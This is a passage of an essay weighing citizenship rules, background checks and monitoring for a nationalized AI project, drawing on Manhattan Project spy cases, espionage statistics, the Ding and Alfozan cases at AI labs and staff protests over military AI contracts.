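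Most recruits got only a routine check. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, investigators looked harder at people whose first check had turned up a warning sign or too little information. These were typically scientists who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control. Officials then weighed the risk against what the person could contribute. Groves recalled that finishing the bomb came first in these decisions, since "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

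J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, was one of the people who started work before their checks were complete, though nobody seems to have counted how many did. He had worked on the bomb since late 1941 with only an interim clearance, and he still had only that when Groves appointed him director in February 1943. He had given money to communist causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former communists. Lansdale writes that the project would ordinarily have refused clearance to someone with that record, and that the officer who investigated Oppenheimer strongly recommended refusing it. Groves looked for another director, didn't find one, and ordered the clearance in July.

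### Enemy aliens

The rules on foreigners were looser than today's. A 1940 law barred non-citizens from secret military contracts unless the head of the government department consented in writing, so officials could admit a foreign scientist without changing any rule, though they were often slow to do so.

Enrico Fermi left Fascist Italy in 1938, after collecting his Nobel Prize in Stockholm. *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)* (Wellerstein, 2012) uses archival letters to trace how the US government then treated him. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, who directed much of the government's wartime science, withheld information from Fermi while waiting for the Army's view. The Army relented only after much protest, and allowed Fermi a subordinate role in a small part of the work at Columbia University. For a time, Fermi and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard needed 90-day permits to travel inside the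 United States, and Fermi's permit listed only five places.

Bush finally got Fermi a full clearance in late 1942, around the time Fermi's team in Chicago started the world's first nuclear reactor. Groves then assigned him a bodyguard who went everywhere with him. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris adds that the guard spoke Italian and had orders to listen secretly to Fermi's conversations. Fermi became a US citizen in 1944, but officials still worried that year that he might take the project's secrets back to Italy after the war.

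Groves trusted Szilard much less. In October 1942 Groves drafted an order to intern Szilard for the rest of the war, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused to sign it. Szilard stayed at the Chicago laboratory, where Army agents followed him but never found any espionage. He was an odd person to suspect of leaking, because in 1939 he and other refugee physicists had tried to persuade their American colleagues, who at first refused, to stop publishing research on splitting uranium.

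Hans Bethe, a German, had an easier time because he became a US citizen in early 1941. Before that, he had sent the Army a paper on how shells penetrate armor, and the Army classified it, so he could no longer see his own work. Two years after becoming a citizen, he was running the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

Wellerstein doubts that the project would have succeeded without its scientists of German, Hungarian and Italian descent. He is probably right, but a citizenship rule would have excluded only some of them. Of the people he lists, Bethe, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner were US citizens before Pearl Harbor. The rule would have excluded Fermi and his fellow Italian Emilio Segrè until 1944 and Szilard until 1943. That would still have been a serious loss, since Fermi and Szilard had invented the reactor together, and the project needed reactors to make plutonium.

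### Two physicists whom Britain kept out of radar

Britain's most valuable military research in early 1940 was on radar, and some of it was done in the physics department at the University of Birmingham. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Austria and Germany who worked in the department, could not join it because they were foreigners. Peierls could guess what his colleagues were doing because the head of the department sometimes asked him for help with the mathematics, pretending that the problems were purely academic. Both men had time to work on uranium, which nobody had thought to make secret.

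Only about one uranium atom in 139 is uranium-235, the type that splits easily. Most physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of ordinary uranium, which no aircraft could carry. Frisch and Peierls asked how much pure uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. There is a minimum size because in a smaller ball, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split more atoms. Their estimate of the minimum was about a pound. The true figure for a bare ball is closer to 50 kilograms, which an aircraft could still carry.

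In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum that explained how a uranium bomb could work, described how to separate the uranium, and warned about the radiation. The British government set up a committee to study their idea but at first excluded both men from it as aliens. Peierls protested, and officials let them join a technical subcommittee. The committee's 1941 report concluded that a bomb was feasible and helped persuade the Americans to take the idea seriously.

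So the exclusion from radar work turned out well for Britain. This is a single case, and most scientists shut out of secret work don't invent something more important. But it shows that a talented researcher excluded from one secret project can still make discoveries that need to be kept secret. If Frisch had been working in a neutral country in 1940, he could have made the same calculation there.

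### The British mission

Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941. The historian Andrew Brown writes that the British showed little interest because they thought they were ahead, but within a year the American program had overtaken theirs. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to combine the work, and development moved to the United States, according to History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*. Frisch, Peierls and Fuchs crossed the Atlantic as members of the British mission.

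The Americans normally required the mission's members to be British. Frisch wasn't, so Britain naturalized him in less than a week. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat refused to change his citizenship, and the Americans waived the requirement for him. Fuchs had become British in 1942, so he already met it.

Groves left the vetting to Britain. The British Supply Mission in North America assured him that British security had cleared every member of the group before the trip, and he accepted this without an American investigation. Groves later wrote that admitting Fuchs was a mistake, but that he could not see how to have avoided it without insulting his country's main ally.

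### What Britain knew about Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933. The German consul in Bristol soon denounced him as a communist. British officials gave this little weight because the Nazi government made the same accusation against many of its opponents. In 1940 Britain interned him with thousands of other Germans and sent him to a camp in Canada. He returned the next year, and Peierls hired him in Birmingham to work on the British bomb project.

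MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had concerns about Klaus Fuchs. In *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, Kassimeris and Price (2023) use MI5's files to show that he was cleared anyway, with Peierls vouching for him. They add that Britain cleared a significant number of communist scientists during the war whom it would have rejected in peacetime. *What’s the Context?* (2020), by the British government's historians, dates Fuchs's clearance to 1941.

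Fuchs was soon spying. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* describes regular meetings in Banbury, near Oxford, where from 1942 he gave secret documents to Ursula Beurton, a Soviet military intelligence agent. The assurance given to Groves the following year omitted MI5's earlier concerns.

In New York, Fuchs worked on separating uranium and gave information to an American courier, Harry Gold. After their first meeting, Gold reported that Fuchs had "obviously worked with our people before", according to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*. In August 1944 the project moved Fuchs to Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave Gold a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first disclosures to that month, but this can't be right, given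 MI5's account and Gold's report.

Timothy Gibbs concludes in his thesis, *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950*, that the atomic spies together brought forward the first Soviet bomb by at least a year. Fuchs, one of those spies, also contributed a lot to the American bomb. Wellerstein includes him among the scientists without whom Los Alamos would have been "gutted".

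### The Americans a citizenship rule would have missed

Theodore Hall grew up in New York and was 18 when the project recruited him from Harvard. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he sought out a Soviet contact and offered his help. He later gave the Soviets information about implosion. An investigator would have had little of his past to examine, because he had barely begun his adult life.

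David Greenglass, also from New York, was an Army machinist at Los Alamos. He sketched the molds for the bomb's shaped explosives and passed the sketches to the network of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass had belonged to the Young Communist League, so a better check might have caught him.

The Army did look for spies, and one of its agents worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. The project's official history, which the Federation cites, records about 100 suspected espionage cases and more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently careless. The Army's agents still didn't catch Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass during the war.

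The table applies a strict rule, under which only US citizens may see secrets, to the people described above.

| Person | Citizenship | Contribution or damage | Under a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | Italian, American from 1944 | Built the first reactor | Out until 1944 |
| Szilard | Hungarian, American from 1943 | Helped invent the reactor | Out until 1943 |
| Bethe | German, American from 1941 | Led theoretical work at Los Alamos | In |
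| Frisch | Austrian, British from 1943 | Measured how much uranium a bomb needed | Out |
| Peierls | German, British from 1940 | Led work on implosion | Out |
| Fuchs | German, British from 1942 | Worked on implosion and spied | Out |
| Hall | American | Spied | In |
| Greenglass | American | Spied | In |

The rule would have excluded one spy out of three, along with four scientists who did important work and never spied. It would have stopped Fuchs only if it had made no exception for people cleared by an ally, and American agencies still accept such assurances from allied governments. His communist past was a better warning than his nationality. Two British cases fit this too. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* names John Cairncross, who was British by birth, as an early source of atomic material for the Soviets. Alan Nunn May, a physicist who confessed in 1946 to spying during the war, was also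 British by birth.

### How well does the comparison fit an AI project?

Los Alamos hired its staff from scratch, so it is a poor guide to taking over an AI lab whose researchers already know the secrets. The laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago are a better comparison because their staff were already working on the bomb when the Army took over the program.

The Berkeley and Chicago laboratories both had trouble with spies. In October 1942, weeks after the Army took over, a Communist Party official advised a party member at Berkeley to keep his job there so that he could learn about the secret work. In March 1942, before the takeover, Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who later worked at the Chicago laboratory, told an old friend about a radioactive bomb after dinner, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. The friend was a Soviet courier, and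 Hiskey was already working for Soviet intelligence.

The Army had the suspects dismissed and, where it could, drafted them. It sent Hiskey, a reserve officer, to northern Canada, where security officers found secret papers in his baggage. Lansdale explains that the project avoided trials because they would have revealed more secrets. A government that took over an AI lab today would have no draft, and it could not easily stop a dismissed foreign researcher from flying home.

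The Manhattan Project's isolation would be harder to copy. Security staff at Los Alamos censored the mail, and the project's censors watched some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for any mention of the work. But Hall could still talk to the Soviets in New York and Fuchs could meet Gold in Santa Fe, because the project sometimes had to let people out. An AI project would have the same problem with its staff, and would also have to protect model weights, which a thief might copy over a network. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that only small groups would need to accept extreme isolation, since most lab work does not require direct access to the full weights.

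The wartime émigrés also had unusually strong reasons to be loyal. Many had fled the governments that the project most feared, and its leaders found no German espionage. The successful spies worked for the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Many Chinese researchers in today's labs came to study or work and still have families in China, so their position differs from Fermi's. But the wartime government did not treat Chinese citizenship as a bar to secret work, and it cleared the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen when China was an ally.

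Groves also faced much less competition for his scientists than an AI project would. According to the Manhattan District's official history of its personnel, employers could refuse to release workers who quit while the project still needed them, which in principle kept them out of other jobs for 60 days. The project had priority for scarce labor, and it often met scientists' salary demands even when it thought they were too high. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month because he found the secrecy unbearable, but he went back to war research at Westinghouse. An AI researcher who objected to the secrecy could leave for a job abroad, in a city such as London, Toronto or Beijing.

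## Does vetting people stop espionage?

Vetting keeps out some spies, but it is weak against people who start spying after they get a clearance, as several of the most damaging American spies did. Barring non-citizens would probably remove some agents whom investigators can't spot, along with a far larger number of innocent people. The companies themselves discovered what was happening in the two best-known AI cases, which involved Google and OpenAI.

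### The case for excluding some nationalities

A background check searches a person's past for debts, lies and crimes, but a foreign government can put pressure on someone whose record is spotless. Suppose a Chinese researcher joins a US lab with no interest in spying. Two years later, a security officer visits her parents in Chengdu and asks about her work, then mentions her brother's business license. The lab could not have predicted that visit from her file when it hired her.

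A 2017 Chinese law adds to the pressure by requiring the country's citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Money can also be an incentive, since Chinese government "talent plans" offer funding to scientists who bring their skills to China.

Investigators also have trouble checking the years an applicant spent in China. They can't expect a Chinese university to answer frankly about any military research she did there, and asking might tell Chinese intelligence that she is about to start sensitive work. They could find nothing suspicious only because they have so little information about her.

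This argument doesn't require most Chinese researchers to be disloyal. If one in a thousand gave in to pressure, a large lab could still lose a valuable method in a short conversation. But as Harris and Harris warn, the same pressure works on some US citizens, and a government can also recruit someone who has no ties to it.

### The fight over the national laboratories

This argument has mostly been about the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, whose research ranges from nuclear weapons to astrophysics and AI. In January 2026 Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, and ten other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from every laboratory's sites, information and technology. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, the department's large AI program, according to The Washington Times (2026). They argued that the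 number of Chinese applicants could overwhelm the department's screeners, and that screeners couldn't tell which scientists had ties to the Chinese Communist Party's 98 million members.

The department had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in recent years. That figure excludes permanent residents, so the senators thought hundreds or even thousands more Chinese citizens might be working in the laboratories. The figure counts people approved for access, not thefts, and the letter complained about visitors as well as employees.

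The senators' claim that China can compel its scientists to hand over what they learn is plausible. But the letter also refers to "Chinese nationals who will turn everything they know over" to the party. No published data on espionage come close to supporting that claim about thousands of people.

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources had heard both sides a year earlier, at a hearing published as *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories in Trump's first term, wanted the strictest rules. The three nuclear weapons laboratories already ban nationals of adversary countries, and he suggested extending the ban to all 17 laboratories. Where exceptions were still allowed, an under secretary would have to approve each one personally, and Congress would get a list of them. He testified that Chinese nationals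 employed at the laboratories had stolen inventions and recruited colleagues into what were effectively "spy cells".

Dabbar also said that when he took the job, department policy allowed laboratory researchers to work for China at the same time. He banned staff from talent programs and restricted outside work on the most sensitive technologies. Rules like these apply to anyone on a Chinese payroll, regardless of nationality, and don't affect a Chinese scientist who has no such arrangement.

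Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that scientists from countries of concern need a serious security review, but he wanted a briefing on the protections Congress had just passed before anyone wrote new ones. He warned that some threats are domestic, and he pointed out that international students earn 60 percent of US doctorates in computer science. He cited the immigrant physicists Fermi and Bethe as precedents.

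Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's top counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed with parts of both arguments. She testified that China deliberately uses scientists, business people and students to acquire technology, and that it tries to exploit its diaspora. She also insisted that the government protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity. Her most useful point for an AI project is that American defenses are mainly set up to detect intelligence officers, military uses and broken laws. They may miss a researcher who legally takes a job in China and uses what he remembers.

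Suspicion at the laboratories has also fallen on the wrong person. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at Los Alamos, spent nine months in solitary confinement after a 1999 indictment on 59 counts. Prosecutors never showed that he spied for anyone. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data, and the judge apologized to him for how the government had treated him.

### Americans who spied

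The best long-run evidence on cleared spies comes from a series of studies by the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which covers Americans who spied against the United States or tried to. The 2017 edition, Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, describes 209 such people between 1947 and 2015.

Most of the people in the series held clearances, though a sizable minority didn't. Most were born in the United States, but naturalized citizens made up about a third of those who began spying after 1990, well above their share of the population. Money was the most common motive during the Cold War, and loyalty to another country became more common afterwards. An earlier edition found that about 80 percent of those who started after 1990 received no payment. The authorities caught some people at their first attempt, while others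 spied for more than 20 years.

These figures are weak evidence about whether clearances work. Cleared people dominate the data partly because they have access to secrets. Millions of Americans have held clearances since 1947, so 209 known offenders is a tiny fraction. The process may have kept out or deterred many more, or spying may be rare. The studies also leave out non-citizens and anyone who was never caught, so they can't show whether a cleared American is less likely to spy than a foreign colleague.

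Individual cases are more informative about how vetting fails. Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for more than two decades when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. His original background check could not have revealed a plan to spy because he had not yet formed one. When he started, he was in debt and going through a divorce. He spied for nine years, passing two polygraph tests and spending far more than his salary.

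Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first sold secrets to the Soviets about three years after he joined the bureau. He continued on and off until his arrest in 2001, and the FBI never gave him a polygraph.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a huge collection of classified files in 2013 because he objected to the agency's surveillance. He had no foreign relatives who could be used to pressure him, and there is no good evidence that he did it for money. Screening for foreign influence and debt would probably not flag someone like him. An AI project might employ quite a few people with strong moral views about the technology.

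The best example of officials failing to act on warnings is the case of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who posted secret documents in an online chat group. His high school had suspended him for remarks about weapons and threats, and the local police had refused him a gun permit over the same remarks. He still got a Top Secret clearance in 2021. His superiors later warned him at least twice about looking at intelligence that his computer-support job didn't require, but they left his access in place. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21.

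### Are people born abroad more likely to spy?

They probably are, on the available figures, though the absolute risk is very low. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favors immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019. He used a broad definition that included commercial espionage and related crimes. Of these, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. The yearly chance that a foreign-born resident was found to have committed such a crime was about 1 in 2.2 million, against 1 in 13.1 million for someone born in the country:

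13.1 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 6

The foreign-born rate was about six times the native-born rate. Because Nowrasteh's politics lean against exclusion, this is useful support for people who favor it. But "foreign-born" includes millions of US citizens, and his rates cover the whole population, so they don't show how a Chinese engineer at an AI lab compares with an American colleague.

The figures also depend on where investigators look. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the lawyer Andrew Kim studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. He sorted defendants by name, a crude method, and found that about one in five of those with Asian names was never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, about twice the share for those with Western names. If the FBI watches one group more closely, it will find more of that group's real thefts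 and accuse more of its innocent members.

Some cases also go against the pattern. A rule requiring U.S. citizenship would not have stopped Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China. He transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, including technology for detecting missile launches, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

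Saudi Arabia used both a citizen and a non-citizen at Twitter, so barring foreigners from the data would have left it with one recruit instead of two. Ahmad Abouammo, who passed users' private data to Saudi officials for bribes, was a US citizen, as SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a guilty verdict for acting as an agent of a foreign government. Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at the company, but he had flown home in 2015, soon after Twitter confronted him.

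### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

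In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department described the theft as "on behalf of China's government". Unlike ordinary trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had that intent or knowledge (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. He wrote that Ding had, at most, "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

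The theft convictions stand for now. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October. So the case is strong evidence that one engineer can take a great deal of a lab's technology but weak evidence that Beijing sends people to do it, although the harm to Google may be much the same.

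The ordinary citizenship rule would have excluded Ding. An individual background check when he was hired in 2019 probably wouldn't have, because prosecutors say the thefts began three years later. Continued vetting would have had a better chance of catching him. People with clearances must report foreign travel and foreign business ties, and Ding was running a company in China while Google employed him. He might not have reported it, but a check of travel records or Chinese business websites could have raised suspicion.

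The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that Google itself detected Ding's copying. According to the indictment, Google noticed an upload in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first files went into his personal account, and found the earlier uploads only when it went back through its records. The indictment also describes a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office to make him seem to be at work while he was in China. A system that compared badge scans with laptop locations might have exposed this within a day.

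### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The OpenAI case is much less settled. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on or about September 30, 2026. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend its meetings. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

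Prosecutors then wrote in a court filing that Alfozan had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). The royal wanted him to join a new Saudi AI initiative, and Alfozan allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

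Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications. He pleaded not guilty in November and faces at most five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. One of the most suspicious details is that a Saudi military official rebooked the flight out of the country for Alfozan's wife and son. According to the same report, his lawyer says the official is the wife's brother-in-law.

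The judge first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. At that hearing, the judge was troubled by the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles's offer to pay any bail he set and compared it to a blank check, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On November 24 he agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

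The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

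If the prosecution's account is right, a strict citizenship rule would have kept Alfozan out of a classified project. Cotton's proposed ban at the national laboratories would not have, since it covers only Chinese nationals. A clearance questionnaire would have asked about his foreign contacts, including officials, and listing a Saudi royal would have worried any adjudicator. If he had left the royal out, investigators would probably not have known, because they don't normally read an applicant's WhatsApp messages.

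The case supports securing meeting rooms more than it supports screening people by nationality. According to prosecutors, an engineer got past the formal access limits with a small recorder and some toilet paper. A locked door with a badge reader might have stopped him. Secure government facilities also ban personal electronics and search for hidden devices, which helps protect meetings from recording by anyone, including Americans.

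### Five agents among 5,000 employees

Spies are so rare that even a good screen mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a nationalized project has 5,000 staff and five of them are foreign agents. Its screen catches 80 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

- Agents caught: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Agents missed: 5 − 4 = 1
- Innocent people flagged: 4,995 × 0.05 ≈ 250

Only 4 of about 254 flagged people, or 1.6 percent, are agents. If the project removes everyone it flags, it loses about 250 innocent employees and still employs the one agent it did not flag.

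Managers could put the flagged group through a second check. If it were just as accurate but made different mistakes, it would clear all but about 12 of the innocent people, but it would also clear one of the four spies on average, leaving about two in the project. During the second check, 250 people either can't work or work under suspicion, and some might leave.

Real screens may be worse. The National Research Council's 2003 review of polygraph testing used a similar example of 10,000 employees and ten spies. A polygraph strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. If it were lenient enough to fail only about 40 innocent people, it would miss eight of the spies. The clearance system as a whole refuses about 2 percent of people, mostly for reasons other than spying, so it probably catches far fewer than 80 percent of spies.

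The same arithmetic can be applied to a citizenship rule. Assume that 40 percent of the 5,000 staff are non-citizens, as in the middle case of the imaginary lab, and that a non-citizen is six times as likely as a citizen to be an agent. The six comes from Nowrasteh's figures for people born abroad, so it only roughly fits non-citizens. On average, four of the five agents would then be non-citizens.

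| Rule | Agents removed, on average | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone | 4 | 250 flagged |
| Screen everyone, but half as well for non-citizens | 2.4 | 250 flagged |
| Exclude non-citizens and screen nobody | 4 | 1,996 excluded |
| Exclude non-citizens and screen citizens | 4.8 | 1,996 excluded and 150 flagged |

Excluding non-citizens removes as many agents as the good screen does, but it affects eight times as many innocent people. Using both rules removes only 0.8 more agents than the good screen alone, so the project excludes about 2,500 innocent people for each extra agent it removes.

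People who favor exclusion would say that the second row is the realistic one, because investigators can't properly check the background of someone who has lived abroad. They may well be right. In that case, adding exclusion to screening removes 2.4 more agents, along with about 830 innocent people for each one. Whether that is worth it depends mostly on what one agent could steal. A government might accept it if a single spy could copy the weights of a decisive weapon, but exclusion would do far more harm than good if the spy could see only a small part of the project.

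### Limiting what a spy can reach

The project can limit how much one agent could steal by restricting access. Suppose only 300 of the 5,000 employees can reach the weights and the most important methods. If the agent who got through the screen is equally likely to be any employee, he has a 6 percent chance (300 ÷ 5,000) of being in that group. The real chance is higher, since a foreign government would tell its agent to aim for a core job or would recruit someone who already had one. But narrowing access still reduces the damage without requiring anyone to guess who the spy is, and it works against a disillusioned American as well as a Chinese agent.

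Continued monitoring addresses the problem Ames posed because it can detect changes after someone is hired. The government now runs automated checks on clearance holders' criminal and financial records, whereas it used to rely mostly on a review every five or ten years. These checks are good at finding arrests and debts, but they would do little to reveal a person who quietly changed her mind about whether her employer should have this technology.

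Records of what people do at work provide more direct evidence of espionage than vetting does. If an engineer uploads hundreds of confidential pages to a personal account, managers can ask him about it, whatever his nationality. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would be better still, and would probably have stopped most of Ding's copying in 2022.

Monitoring produces false alarms too. If a system wrongly flags one employee in a thousand each day, a staff of 5,000 generates five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 in a working year. But a security officer can often settle one in minutes by looking at a single file transfer. A doubt about someone's parents in Hangzhou can take months to settle, and it may never go away. Teixeira's case shows that alarms are useless if nobody acts on them.

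Monitoring does less to protect algorithmic secrets, because a researcher can pass them on in conversation without leaving a log entry. The case for strict vetting is therefore strongest for the few dozen people who understand the most valuable methods, and much weaker for the thousands who could do their work without learning them.

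## Would researchers leave, and what would their departure cost?

If a takeover classified a lab's whole codebase, the citizenship rule would probably remove more researchers than resignations would. Among those who could stay, perhaps 5 to 30 percent would quit in the first year, depending mostly on what happened to their pay and shares. That range is a guess, because no such takeover has happened, but past protests and investigations suggest that far more people think about leaving than leave.

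### Exclusion and resignation

At the imaginary lab with 1,000 technical staff, classifying everything would leave 400 non-citizens without work, even if they wanted to stay. The 240 on visas would have the least time. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. The 160 people with green cards could stay in the United States and look for other work.

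Other people would have a choice. An American might refuse to apply for a clearance. A Canadian moved to the unclassified part of the lab could keep her salary but might prefer a more interesting job in Toronto.

Pay would matter a lot in whether researchers stayed. The Institute for Law & AI names federal pay ceilings as one reason the government can't keep hundreds of AI specialists on its permanent staff. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and senior lab researchers can earn several times that, much of it in shares. Contractors could keep paying company salaries, so pay cuts would mainly affect people who became civil servants through a buyout.

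Shares also keep people in their jobs, because employees usually receive them gradually and lose the rest if they quit. If the government confiscated the company, as Ackerman proposes, that incentive to stay would disappear. If it bought every share at full price, some researchers could afford to retire immediately. The government could avoid both problems by paying for the shares over several years, and only to people who stayed.

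Federal employees also face restrictions after they leave. For example, a former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract she handled. The institute warns that such limits could interfere with people's careers long after brief service.

People with compartmented access normally have to report private trips abroad in advance and, for the rest of their lives, submit their writing for review. These rules would bother academics more than most lab researchers, whose employers already keep their best methods secret.

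There is also a strong reason to stay. If the project had the best models and the most computing power, an ambitious researcher might accept a lot of inconvenience to work there. Los Alamos had this advantage, and very few scientists left on principle. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Historians often describe him as the only scientist there who resigned for moral reasons.

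### Many signatures, few resignations

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, so the protest succeeded without many people giving up their jobs.

The disputes of 2026 followed a similar pattern. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees at Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter urging their own companies to refuse too. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By March the letter had nearly 900 signatures, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy.

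That person was Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware. She said she resigned on "principle" after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). The Decoder (2026) corrected its first report to say that she was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering, so her departure may look like a larger loss to research than it was.

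Google signed a contract for classified military work in April, and about 1,000 people had signed a protest letter by early May, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026). At least four employees then resigned publicly:

- In June a Google director left over the company's military contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.
- In July the safety researcher Alex Turner left Google DeepMind. He had spent months asking for stronger restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.
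- In October the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch left DeepMind. 王 (2026), relaying BBC interviews in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, reports his view that Google had no apparent power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI.
- Later that month Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

Four public resignations against 1,000 signatures is 0.4 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent for Maven. Both figures underestimate the share of objectors who left, because some people leave without announcing why, and the BBC found others who were already leaving. The number of signatures may also understate the opposition. A person Fortune interviewed said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize.

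The letters show that many lab employees dislike some military uses of AI, but not that those employees would quit. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, which can mean losing a salary, unvested shares and a visa.

A takeover would probably cause more resignations than these contracts did. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori describes joining DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. She could do that work at a company with a military contract, and she stayed for about six months after Google signed the Pentagon deal. Inside a nationalized project, nobody could avoid working for the government by changing teams. But the 2026 protesters mostly objected to particular uses of AI, and some might accept a public project that ruled out those uses.

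### What investigations did to scientists of Chinese origin

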